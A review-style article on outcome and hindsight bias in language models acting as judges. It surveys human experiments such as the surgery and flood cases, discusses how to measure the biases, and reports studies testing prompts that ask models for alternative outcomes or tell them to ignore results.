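# Do prompts that ask for alternative outcomes reduce outcome and hindsight bias in language models acting as judges?

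## What outcome and hindsight bias are, and how to tell whether a prompt removes them

People who know how a decision turned out tend to judge it by that result, which is outcome bias, and to believe the result was easier to foresee than it was, which is hindsight bias. Psychologists have studied both biases for decades. They now matter for language models too, because researchers and companies use these models to grade programs, essays and the work of other AI systems, often after showing them the result. One remedy, borrowed from work with people, is to have the model describe other ways things could have gone before it gives a score.

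Coding agents are language models that carry out software tasks with tools such as file search and code execution. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave such agents Python projects with an unrepaired bug and asked for a regression test, a small program that should fail while the bug is there and pass once it is fixed. Another language model then read the record of each attempt and rated the quality of the work on five scales, including grounding, reproduction and specificity. In one condition, this judge saw only the record. In another, it was also told what had happened when the researchers ran the finished test on the buggy code. The instructions were the same in both conditions and never asked for a prediction.

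The scores still changed, and across 1,255 attempts they now tracked much more closely whether the test really worked, which the researchers established separately with a repair that neither agent nor judge had seen. For the main judge, AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, rose from 0.728 to 0.831. Yan and colleagues describe this kind of disclosure as a default in deployed evaluation software. It also occurs in research. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), three current models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) assessed how coding agents had checked their own work, and the material given to each judge included the benchmark results.

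Whether the judge in the regression-test study was biased or made sensible use of a relevant fact depends on what the score is supposed to measure.

### Two biases in one example

A model judge is a language model asked to score or rule on a decision, a program, an essay or another agent's work. Its output may be a number, a yes or no, a preference between two candidates or a choice from a list. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes this output as a function of the material under evaluation and its context, such as the instructions. Either the material or the context can include the result. The blind score is the score a judge gives when neither includes the result, and the informed score is the score the same judge gives the same material when the input states the result.

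Outcome bias means rating the quality of a decision by how it turned out, when the result gives no information about what the decider could have known. Baron and Hershey (1988) point out in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* that taking outcomes into account is not in itself biased, since an outcome sometimes reveals something about the decision.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to give a result a higher prior probability after learning that it happened than one would have given without knowing. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) gives the example of a voter who put Barack Obama's chances of winning at 60% in August 2008 and, after he won, concluded that they must have been at least 80%. The classic demonstration is a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), in which readers who learned how an episode had ended judged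 that ending to have been more likely.

A small calculation shows how the two come apart. Suppose a reviewer approves a program for release. On everything the reviewer knows, the program is good with probability 0.5. A good release is worth 10 and a bad one costs 4, so approval has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3, and approving is reasonable. Afterwards somebody runs a test that good programs fail 20% of the time and bad programs fail 80% of the time. The program fails. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is good is now

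0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2.

A judge who has to say whether the program is good should therefore lower that probability from 0.5 to 0.2. The same judge should also recommend pulling the release, because its expected value is now 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.2. But approving it was still reasonable given what the reviewer knew at the time.

The judge could also be asked how likely the failure was, given what was known at the time of approval. The answer is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. A judge that says 70% after seeing the failure shows hindsight bias, even if it doesn't change its mark for the approval. If it correctly says 50% but cuts the approval from 6 points to 4 because the program failed, it shows outcome bias without hindsight bias.

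Outcome bias and hindsight bias often occur together. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, ran ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people and found that a harmful outcome made people think harm had been more probable, which made them more willing to call someone negligent. Baron and Hershey's diagram shows the same indirect effect, in which the result changes the judged probability and that changes the rating, along with a direct effect of the result on the rating. They told their subjects the probabilities to isolate the direct effect. A prompt that asks for other possible outcomes might well correct a judge's estimate of how likely the failure was but leave the direct effect in place, and a study that measures only probabilities would miss this.

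### When a result is evidence

A result is evidence about a question if, given the information the judge already has, the result would be more likely under one answer than under another. The failed test is evidence about whether the program is good. It is usually evidence about whether approving the program was reasonable only when the judge lacks information that the reviewer had.

Baron and Hershey sort the relevant information by who has it. Only the decider has Actor Information, only the judge has Judge Information, and both have Joint Information. The outcome is Judge Information, but when there is a lot of Actor Information, the outcome is evidence about it. In the program example, suppose the judge doesn't know how the reviewer worked. Half of all reviewers are careful, and 90% of the programs they approve are good. The other half are careless, and only 50% of the programs they approve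 are good. A program approved by a careful reviewer then fails the test with probability 0.26, and one approved by a careless reviewer fails with probability 0.5. The failure therefore lowers the probability that this reviewer was careful from 0.5 to about 0.34, so the judge is right to mark the approval down a little. If the judge has a full record of what the reviewer checked and found, the failure no longer justifies a lower mark.

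Courts face the same problem with juries and have mostly tried to keep jurors from learning outcomes. But the *Columbia Law Review* essay *Hindsight Evidence* argues that bad outcomes can be evidence of bad decisions, and it sets out a framework for how much weight to give them.

In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, the philosopher Brian Hedden accepts the point about hidden information and adds that a result can be informative even to a judge who has seen all the original evidence, because people are often unsure what the evidence supports. In one of his examples, you analyse data on a chemical and a rare cancer, but you have forgotten how to write one step of the formula. One version puts an exposed person's risk at 0.999 and the other at 0.001, and you think each version is equally likely to be right. Then you learn that an exposed person got the cancer. You should now be nearly certain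 that 0.999 was the right reading, and so that the data had strongly supported a cancer all along. Hedden concludes that some debiasing efforts, including instructions to consider the opposite, may make judgments worse. He allows that people can also shift their judgments too far, or for reasons unrelated to evidence.

This objection applies strongly to model judges. A model that reads a long record of another agent's work may well be unsure how good the work is, and a test result helps it decide. A good regression test should fail on buggy code, and in the regression-test study, all 208 tests that really worked came from the 722 that had run and failed on the buggy code. The verdict was therefore informative about the product. Yan and colleagues object instead that an evaluator who already has the verdict, and who asks for a quality score to learn something more, gets the verdict back in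 another form.

The objection does not hold when the judge is told the risks. If the material states that an operation kills 8% of patients, as in one of Baron and Hershey's cases, the judge learns nothing from a death about what the surgeon should have expected. The judge does not have to infer what the surgeon privately knew or interpret difficult evidence.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tests how much this matters for current models. In its experiment, a model chose between two interchangeable tools, each with a log of 180 to 365 past runs. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. One more failure hardly changes such a record, so a tool with 216 successes in 240 runs only drops from 90.0% to 89.6%. After the better tool failed by chance, a model wrote a lesson for future runs. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson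 and the full log and picked a tool. Across 11 models, the fresh sessions picked the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

In half of the cases, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. Without that statement, a reader could take a failure as a sign that something had just broken. After subtracting the shift among readers of the irrelevant note, the shift toward the worse tool after a failure was 18.1 percentage points without the statement and 4.2 points with it. Nakayashiki could therefore call only the 4.2-point shift a clear error. A study that used only logs without the statement would have reported a much larger bias than it could justify.

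### The remedies on offer

An ignore instruction is one sentence in the prompt that tells the judge to set the result aside. It works only if the model can do so.

An as-if-unknown instruction requires the judge to simulate its own ignorance by saying what it would have answered had it not known the result. Experimenters give people the same task in what Roese and Vohs call the hypothetical design, where one group learns the outcome and has to answer as if it had not.

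An alternative-generation prompt makes the judge write out other outcomes or explanations before it scores. The best-known form, consider-the-opposite, asks for reasons why the contrary result could have been right. Intelligence analysts and project planners have procedures based on the same idea. People who know a result tend to think of whatever fits it. Baron and Hershey give the example of a patient who dies during surgery. The death draws attention to the risk as an argument against operating, and that argument stays salient when people try to think the case through afresh. Asking for alternatives is meant to make the judge consider the arguments it would otherwise neglect.

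A blinded copy is a fresh run of the same model on the input with the biasing fact removed. The original judge can read the copy's answer, or the user can adopt that answer directly. People can't consult a version of themselves that doesn't know the biasing fact. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, built a blinded-copy tool for cases where the biasing fact was a person's race or gender, or the user's opinion.

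### Two measures that can disagree

The simplest way to measure the effect of a result is to change it and see whether the judgment changes. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to twelve biases of model judges. The researchers altered one feature of the input, for example by padding an answer or attaching a fake citation, and counted any change in the judgment as a sign of bias. That rule works for padding, which should never affect the judgment. But a result can be relevant, as the program example shows, so the rule works for results only when the question and the material make the result irrelevant.

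The natural measure of outcome bias is the outcome gap, which is the score a judge gives when told of a good result minus the score it gives when told of a bad one, with all else equal. An unbiased judge has a gap of zero. Baron and Hershey defined outcome bias in their data the same way, as the mean rating after success minus the mean rating after failure.

A weakness of the gap is that it leaves out the blind score. Distance from the blind score includes it, by averaging the absolute difference between each item's informed and blind scores. For example, a judge might rate a decision 6.0 when blind, 7.0 after a good result and 4.5 after a bad one. With a prompt meant to reduce the bias, the informed scores might become 4.0 and 3.5.

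| | Blind score | After good result | After bad result | Outcome gap | Distance from blind score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the prompt | 6.0 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| With the prompt | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 |

The prompt reduced the outcome gap by four fifths, but it also made the judge harsher regardless of the outcome. As a result, the average distance from an uninformed judge's scores rose from (1.0 + 1.5) / 2 = 1.25 to (2.0 + 2.5) / 2 = 2.25. This can happen in practice. Christian and Mazor found that instructions to disregard race and gender partly reduced group bias but moved the answers further from the blind ones.

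A small distance guarantees a small gap, because two informed scores that are both close to the blind score must be close to each other. The gap can never exceed twice the distance. The reverse does not hold, as the table shows, since the informed scores can be close to each other but far from the blind score. Averaging the gap across decisions can also hide bias. If a prompt leaves a gap of +2 on one decision and overcorrects to −2 on another, the mean gap is zero even though both verdicts still depend on luck.

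Distance can also mislead, because a judge that samples its answers will vary somewhat on identical input. Even a judge that ignores outcomes will therefore show some distance, so one needs to know the distance between two blind runs for comparison. Yan and colleagues avoided most of this problem by running their judges at temperature 0, which removes the randomness in word choice, and measured the judge's consistency separately at a higher temperature.

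A study also has to run its prompt on the blind version of the decision, to tell whether the prompt makes the judge more severe in general or only when a result is present. Suppose the prompt in the table lowers the blind score to 3.75. The informed scores of 4.0 and 3.5 are then each only 0.25 away from it, so the prompt has nearly removed the influence of the result. It has also made the judge more severe, which a user could correct by rescaling. If the blind score stays at 6.0 under the prompt, the judge is marking decisions down because a result is present, whether good or bad. The blind score is only a reference point and may be wrong, since a model can misread a decision without any outcome bias.

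### What a fair test has to control

To test for outcome bias, the experimenter has to assign results at random. Outside an experiment, better work tends to succeed more often, so a judge that gives successful work higher marks may only be responding to its quality. Nakayashiki wrote scripts for good and bad choices of tool, then gave each script both a success and a failure, keeping the text before the result identical. The assigned result should also be one that could have gone either way. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge confirmed that a database migration had moved all 200 rows, but still failed the run because a false note from a supposed expert said otherwise. This is a serious fault, but it shows deference to a source on a fact the judge could check, rather than outcome bias. A transient outage or a stated gamble is a cleaner test.

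The material should be unpublished, or at least later than the model's training data. Otherwise the model may already know the outcome when it gives its blind score. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of the headline "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients". A model whose training data cover July 2020 has probably learned what the share price did next, so its forecast may be a memory. This contamination makes a judge look less biased than it is, because a blind score that already reflects the result will be close to the informed one. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used items from a public collection and therefore describes the result as a shift after disclosure, without guaranteeing that memory played no part.

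A test of alternative generation also needs a comparison prompt that asks for a response of the same length but no alternatives, such as a summary of the case. Writing out three other outcomes makes the model produce more text before it gives a number, and the extra text alone can change that number. Yan and colleagues found that a mid-sized judge's AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.700 when it reasoned before scoring, even though the prompt didn't ask it to consider alternatives. Without an equal-length comparison, researchers can't tell whether an improvement came from the alternatives or from the extra text.

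Finally, the judge must still score good decisions higher than bad ones. A judge that gives every decision a 5, both blind and with the outcome shown, has an outcome gap of zero and a distance of zero, but it can't distinguish good decisions from bad ones. The test set therefore needs both decisions that were good and decisions that were bad given what the decider knew, and the prompt must leave the difference between their scores roughly unchanged. Asking for alternative outcomes carries a particular risk of shrinking that difference, because a model that has just written a plausible case for every outcome has a reason to put every score in the middle.

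## The surgery case: rating a decision after the patient lives or dies

The standard test of outcome bias in people is a short story about a heart operation, which Baron and Hershey wrote for the first of their five experiments. A 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other it fails and the man dies. Readers rate the physician's decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) through 0 (the decision and its opposite are equally good) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The instructions include a reminder to judge the thinking behind the decision.

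The risk of death is 8% in both versions, so the outcomes differ only because of luck. Baron and Hershey chose that figure after a pilot study because it made the decision look difficult.

### The original experiments

Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania each rated fifteen medical cases, with matching cases spaced far apart. Their mean rating of the physician's decision to operate on the heart was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. The average gap across all seven matched pairs was 0.70. Students rated the success higher in 44% of comparisons, the failure higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answers, so the design probably understated the effect.

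The experimenters asked the last eight students whether they ought to take the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet the seven still showed a significant bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated successes higher than failures, by 0.29 to 1.43 points. An instruction to ignore the outcome would have told the seven to follow a rule they already accepted.

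The later experiments ruled out some explanations that did not involve bias. Participants might have inferred from a patient's death that the physician was a poor surgeon, so in the fourth experiment someone other than the physician who made the decision always performed the operation. Success still raised ratings of the decision by 2.9 points on a scale from −30 to 30. The third experiment replaced medicine with gambles on a fair roulette wheel. Choosing an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 received a mean rating of 7.5 when the gamble won and −6.5 when it lost. When a man took the certain $200 instead, his choice was rated 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

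In the fifth experiment, the outcome led people to trust the worse decision-maker. Students read about a classmate who drew two cards, with a red card winning $20 for both of them. In one condition, the classmate drew first from a deck with an unknown share of red cards and then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching makes less sense after a red card than after a black one, which suggests that the unknown deck is poor. But when students read that the classmate won both times, and so had switched after a red card, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and 1 became less willing. When the classmate lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

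Baron and Hershey also tested whether outcome bias arises because a result draws attention to the arguments that fit it, the explanation that makes alternative-generation prompts appealing. In the second experiment, 41 students rated each decision and then rated the importance of reasons for and against it. When a physician had chosen surgery, a good result made the favourable reasons seem more important. They found no such shift when the patient had made the choice, or in cases about diagnostic tests, although outcome bias appeared in both. They concluded that attention explains the bias at most in part. A prompt that recalled every neglected argument might therefore still leave some of the bias.

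### The same case with larger samples

Twenty students are too few to estimate the size of an effect precisely. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Before giving any ratings, participants had to correctly answer questions about the story, including one about the 8% risk. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average when the surgery succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. When the patient had made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90.

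A still larger replication is in *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered about 500 questions. The operation kills 8% of patients in the version where the man lives and 2% in the version where he dies, so a reader who went by the stated risk should rate the decision higher in the version where he dies. Participants rated it higher in the version where he lives, both at first and when they answered the same version again about four weeks later.

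| Physician's decision to operate | Stated risk (success / failure version) | Mean after success | Mean after failure | Outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 original, 20 people | 8% / 8% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| 2023 replication, 345 people | 8% / 8% | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| 2025 dataset, first answer, 2,058 people | 8% / 2% | 1.66 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 2025 dataset, second answer, same people | 8% / 2% | 1.64 | 1.04 | 0.60 |

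The gap is smaller in the 2025 dataset than in the 2023 replication, perhaps because the lower risk made the fatal decision look better. The samples and the wording of the scale also differ, so we can't tell from this comparison whether risk explains the smaller gap. The 0.78 still probably understates the effect of the result itself, since the lower risk should raise ratings of the fatal decision.

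These experiments measure the outcome gap but not how far the ratings are from the blind score. Aiyer and colleagues point out that neither their study nor the original included a group that never learned the result. The gap could therefore come from success raising the ratings, failure lowering them, or both.

Participants in the two studies differed on whether the outcome should affect their ratings, possibly because the 1988 students had read both versions, which makes it easy to see that only luck differed. Most of the 2023 participants said that the outcome should count, with averages above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Only 44 people answered 1 or 2, and even they rated the decision higher on average after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96). A model judge usually sees one case with one result, as the 2023 participants did. If it has learned from human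 ratings, it may also have learned that results count, and a prompt that asks only for "decision quality" would not instruct it to ignore them.

### How a bad result becomes blame

Philosophers call a related problem moral luck. For example, if two people drive equally carefully and a child runs in front of one of the cars, the driver who kills the child seems more to blame. Kneer and Skoczeń studied such judgments with a story about a farmer, Ms. Russel, whose seasonal workers live near a river that flooded two years earlier. This year she expects no flood and spends the flood-protection money on the workers' kitchens. The river stays low in one ending, while in the other an unforeseen downpour floods the lodgings and kills a worker and his two children.

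In the first experiment, 169 people each read one ending. They then rated how likely a flood had been, how good Ms. Russel's reasons were for expecting none, whether she should have been aware of a substantial risk (negligence), and how much blame and punishment she deserved. The fatal ending shifted every rating against her. Kneer and Skoczeń then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. The outcome changed what readers thought Ms. Russel had reason to expect, which changed how negligent they thought she was, which in turn changed how much they blamed her. Once the analysis accounted for these steps, the outcome had no significant further effect on blame. However, about two thirds of the effect on punishment came directly from the outcome.

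The order of the questions may have contributed to this pattern. Everyone rated probability before blame, and people who have just rated a flood as likely may want their later answers to be consistent with that rating. The experiments that changed what readers knew or did before they judged provide stronger evidence. The table gives the effect of the fatal ending in each experiment, in standard deviations.

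| What readers of the flood story saw or did | Judged probability of a flood | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one ending | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Compared both endings side by side | not significant | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Estimated the probability before learning the ending | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Read two possible endings, then learned which one happened | not significant | 0.48 | 0.44 |
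| Read an expert's statement that the risk had been 5% | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Kneer and Skoczeń used the side-by-side comparison to test whether the effect is a bias at all. When people saw both farmers together, about four fifths gave them the same probability, to within five points out of 100, which suggests they did not believe the flood showed that the risk had been higher. A majority also blamed the farmers equally, which Kneer and Skoczeń take as evidence against philosophers' assumption that most people find the unlucky person more blameworthy. But only 49% assigned equal punishment, which means many people think punishment should depend on results. A model asked how severely to penalise an agent for a failure may also be answering a question about punishment, and if so, a difference between its answers after good and bad outcomes is harder to call a bias.

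Estimating the probability beforehand helped little, but reading two possible endings helped more. In that experiment's comparison group, which read a single ending, the effects were 0.94 on blame and 1.22 on punishment. The second ending cut the effect on blame by about half and the effect on punishment by almost two thirds. Kneer and Skoczeń repeated all of the designs with a story about a driver who speeds through an intersection. In the pooled data, the second ending significantly reduced the effect on every measure except recklessness. This is encouraging for alternative generation, but the experimenters gave participants the other ending, whereas a model under an alternative-generation prompt has to think of one.

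When an expert stated the correct probability, the outcome's effects on judged probability and negligence were too small to detect, but a bad outcome still increased blame by 0.38 standard deviations. Hindsight bias is therefore one cause of outcome bias, but the outcome also affects blame directly. The surgery case also suggests a direct effect, since its readers knew the risk too.

The separation isn't perfect, because people don't always accept the risk they are given. More than half of the readers who saw the expert's 5% gave a higher probability of a flood. Some readers of the surgery case may also have decided that this patient's risk was higher than 8%, as Baron and Hershey acknowledge. None of the three surgery studies asked for a probability after the result, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from such doubts. An alternative-generation prompt that corrected only the judged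 probability would help more when the material doesn't state the risk than when it does.

### Tests on language models

One of the few studies to put a case like this to language models is part of the 2025 dataset. Toubia and colleagues built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, that person's answers to the other questions and telling it to respond as that person would. All the twins rated the physician's decision correct or clearly correct, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the two versions of the case.

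The model was predicting how particular people would answer. Those people did show a gap, so its answers were poor predictions, not evidence that it had no outcome bias. The twins also seemed unusually well disposed towards medicine, which may have hidden a gap, since ratings that are all near the top of a scale leave little room for one. Only 4% of the twins refused a vaccine with a 5% risk of death that would prevent a flu with a 10% risk, compared with about 45% of the people.

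The change in the stated risk can also hide outcome bias. Suppose a judge rates a decision half a point higher when the risk is 2% instead of 8%, and half a point lower when the patient dies. The two effects cancel, so the judge gives both stories the same rating despite a clear outcome bias. The unequal risks strengthen the evidence of bias in people, because people preferred the riskier decision, but they make the absence of a gap in the twins hard to interpret. Using 8% in both stories would have avoided this.

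By contrast, Nakayashiki reports that language models showed much larger effects than people did when Almeida and colleagues (2024) replicated a study on hindsight and legal responsibility.

Nakayashiki's own experiment, in which models wrote lessons after a tool succeeded or failed by chance, is the closest test on current models, although it measured later choices and not ratings. The 11 models fell into two groups, which the average does not show. Grok 4.7, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Kimi K3, Mistral Large 4, Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote lessons that let bad luck influence the next choice. For three Claude models and two GPT-6 models, any such effect was below 10 percentage points. A chance failure of the better tool pushed later choices towards the worse one, but a lucky success of the worse tool had almost no such effect.

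The instructions may explain part of this. After a failure, the standard prompt asked the model for recovery procedures, which encourages it to look for something to change even when the choice was sound. Nakayashiki tried two other prompts, neither of which asked for alternative outcomes. The first added three sentences telling the model to judge the decision only on what was known beforehand, and not to treat a single outcome as proof. Fresh sessions then picked the worse tool after a chance failure in 7.5% of cases, down from 11.6%. The second prompt used the same wording after success and failure and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change. With this prompt the figure was 3.1%, compared with 0.4% for sessions that read an irrelevant note. The added sentences removed a little over a third of the excess over that 0.4%, and the neutral prompt removed about three quarters.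 The second prompt changed two things at once, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

### Why famous cases make poor tests

If a current model rated the original surgery case, its answer would be hard to interpret, because the 1988 paper has more than 1,000 citations and the model has very likely seen both the story and the finding in training. It might rate the fatal version lower because the study's participants did, or it might recognise the test and give the textbook answer that outcomes are irrelevant. Models can have trouble setting aside what they learned in training. When Toubia and colleagues asked the digital twins for the number of African countries in the United Nations, 98.8% gave the correct figure of 54, although they were supposed to be imitating people who often didn't know it.

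*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) tested whether models copy a bias they read about. The bias was loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. A score of 1 means equal weight, and a score of 2 means that losses count double. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both from 2024, had to accept or reject a series of coin tosses that would win $6 or lose an amount starting at $2. Before answering in each session, the model read the abstract of one of three reviews of loss aversion in people, or no abstract. The researchers ran 100 sessions per model in each condition.

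Both models scored higher on loss aversion after reading the abstract of a review that reported a higher average in people. GPT-4o scored 1.09 with no abstract, 1.79 after an abstract that reported an average of 1.96, and 1.04 after one that reported 1.07. Qwen's scores after the same two abstracts differed much less, at 1.17 and 1.05. When GPT-4o was given the full papers, it scored 1.52 and 1.08. The review that reported 1.96 describes loss aversion as a disproportionate tendency, so GPT-4o adopted a pattern that its source presented as a bias.

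This result is weaker because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, and a model that has just read about loss-averse people could take that as a request to answer like them. In another experiment, which had no such instruction, the models read about an invented study whose participants were either loss averse or the reverse. GPT-4o scored about 1.24 after reading about loss-averse participants and 1.07 after reading about the reverse, while Qwen scored 1.74 and about 0.93. Changing the size of the invented study from 43 participants to 10,583 made almost no difference, although a small sample is much weaker evidence of how people behave.

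Yechiam and Tarabeih did not test outcome bias, and they put the findings in the prompt instead of relying on what the models remembered from training. Their results therefore don't show that a model would copy the 1988 ratings from memory, but they make copying a plausible explanation for any human-like gap between ratings on the surgery case. An experimenter can't rule out copying by citing the original study's sample size or the word "bias" in its title.

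A new story avoids most of the difficulty, because there would be no published averages for the model to repeat. The story could keep the structure of the surgery case, with a stated risk and a result that depends on chance, but concern a decision that no published experiment has used. The experimenter could also pair each result with both a high and a low risk. A sound judge's ratings should then change with the risk but not with the result.

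## Asking models what they would have predicted, after telling them what happened

The surgery studies measured how people rate a decision, not how predictable its result seemed to them. Experimenters usually measure hindsight bias by comparing probability estimates from people who know the result with estimates from people who don't, as Fischhoff did in the 1970s. Researchers have tried two versions of this method on language models, asking the model either to estimate what uninformed people would guess or to say what it would have predicted itself.

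### Guessing what uninformed people would say

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias. In the hindsight test, the model estimates what evaluators who don't know the true value would guess. One version of the prompt includes the true value and the other leaves it out.

The tests came from pairs of templates that differed only in the part meant to trigger the bias. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was among the most capable of its time, filled the gaps with details from 200 management scenarios. In one of these, a clinical operations manager decides whether to go ahead with Phase 3 trials. With five tests per scenario, there were 1,000 tests for each bias. Each model answered the two versions in separate calls and could reason freely before choosing from a fixed list of options.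 Malberg and colleagues then scored each pair of answers with the same formula for every bias:

score = k × (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) / max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two answers, y₁ and y₂ are reference values, and k is a constant. Scores run from −1 to 1. The study found evidence of each of the 30 biases, including hindsight bias, in at least some of the 20 models.

The score measures relative movement, so it is a poor guide to the size of a shift. Suppose the true value is 70%, both reference values equal it, and k is 1. A model that guesses 60% without the true value and 70% with it scores (10 − 0) / 10 = 1, the maximum. A model that moves from 0% to 60% scores only (70 − 10) / 70 = 0.86, although its answer changed six times as much. The answer scales were also coarse, with either seven points or eleven steps from 0% to 100%, so a single answer could not move by 2 or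 3 percentage points.

A more basic difficulty is that the true value is evidence about what other people would guess. Suppose the evaluators know enough about the subject that their average guess falls halfway between 50% and the true value. If the true value is 90%, their average guess will be 70%. A model that answers 50% without the true value and 70% with it has made a correct inference, but a test that counts any movement toward the true value as bias would mark it as biased.

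### One forecast and three ways of asking again

Jhang avoids this problem by asking about the event itself. The 105 items come from COPA, a 2011 public collection of everyday cause-and-effect puzzles. Each item has a short situation and two possible outcomes, which need not exclude each other or cover every possibility. Jhang used 15 items to check the procedure and based the results on the other 90.

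Each model judged both outcomes of every item under four conditions.

| Condition | What the prompt discloses | What the prompt asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The situation | The probability of the outcome |
| Reconstruction with ignore instruction | The situation and the fact that the outcome happened | A prediction "from the situation alone", setting the outcome aside |
| Reconstruction without ignore instruction | The same | The same retrospective prediction, with no instruction to set the outcome aside |
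| Repeated forecast question | The same | The probability of the outcome, in the words of the original forecast question |

The blind score is the forecast a model makes without knowing the outcome. Every question went to a fresh session, so the model could not see its forecast and repeat it.

The hindsight shift is the average change from forecast to reconstruction over the two outcomes. If F is the forecast for an outcome and R is the reconstruction after the prompt has disclosed that same outcome, then

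shift = ½ × {[R(outcome 1) − F(outcome 1)] + [R(outcome 2) − F(outcome 2)]}.

In an invented item, a man leaves his bicycle unlocked outside a shop. In one outcome somebody steals it, and in the other it is still there when he returns. A model forecasts 20% for the theft and 75% for the bicycle still being there. In a new session, the model is told that somebody stole the bicycle, and it estimates that it would have forecast 30% for the theft. In another, it is told that the bicycle was still there and gives 81% for that outcome. The shift is ½ × (10 + 6) = 8 percentage points, which is ordinary hindsight bias. If the estimates were 17% and 74%, the shift would be ½ × (−3 − 1) = −2 percentage points, meaning that the model rated what happened as slightly less predictable after the fact than before.

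### The shift was small and mostly negative

Jhang ran the experiment on four current commercial configurations (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning effort) and two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B. The table gives average shifts in percentage points. The shifts without the ignore instruction are the shifts with it plus Jhang's estimate of the effect of dropping it. The last column shows the average answer when the prompt disclosed an outcome and repeated the forecast question.

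| Model | Shift with ignore instruction (95% interval) | Shift without it | Answer to the repeated forecast question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 (−3.6 to −1.0) | +46.0 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 (−4.8 to −1.6) | +0.8 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | −1.9 (−4.0 to 0.0) | +9.0 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | −4.0 (−6.0 to −2.1) | −3.1 | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 (−2.8 to 2.8) | +49.6 | 93% |
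| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 (−12.2 to −3.2) | +46.4 | 94% |

With the ignore instruction, no model showed the human pattern of giving higher probabilities to known outcomes, on average. All four commercial configurations gave lower probabilities to outcomes they had been told about than they gave when forecasting. Jhang's preregistered analysis tested only for increases, so the decreases are descriptive findings. In the commercial models, the decreases are also all smaller than 5 points, which Jhang had set before collecting the main data as the smallest effect worth caring about.

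Dropping the instruction raised the shift in every model. The increase was 3.93 points in Sonnet and 0.85 in Flash at high effort, the two configurations for which Jhang had preregistered this test. In the other configurations, it ranged from 11 to 54 points. These are by far the largest effects in the experiment, but Jhang reports them only descriptively.

A rise of 46 points is hard to explain as hindsight bias alone. If a model's forecasts averaged about 50%, which is plausible when many items pair a likely outcome with an unlikely one, its reconstructions would have averaged about 96%. The model may have been reporting whether the outcome happened instead of estimating how predictable it was. The last column of the table fits this reading. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 100% every time the prompt disclosed an outcome and repeated the forecast question, which is correct if the question is about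 what happened. Sonnet and high-effort Flash averaged only about 75%, so they must sometimes have interpreted the same question as a request for a forecast. These two configurations also changed least without the ignore instruction. Low-effort Flash fits less well, because it averaged 94% but shifted by only 9 points.

For anyone who uses a model judge, the size of the error may matter more than its cause. A judge that is asked how foreseeable a failure was, but answers with the probability that it occurred, will rate nearly every failure as foreseeable. One explicit instruction brought the average answer back to within a few points of the forecast in five of the six configurations. Instructions to disregard race and gender were less effective in Christian and Mazor's experiments.

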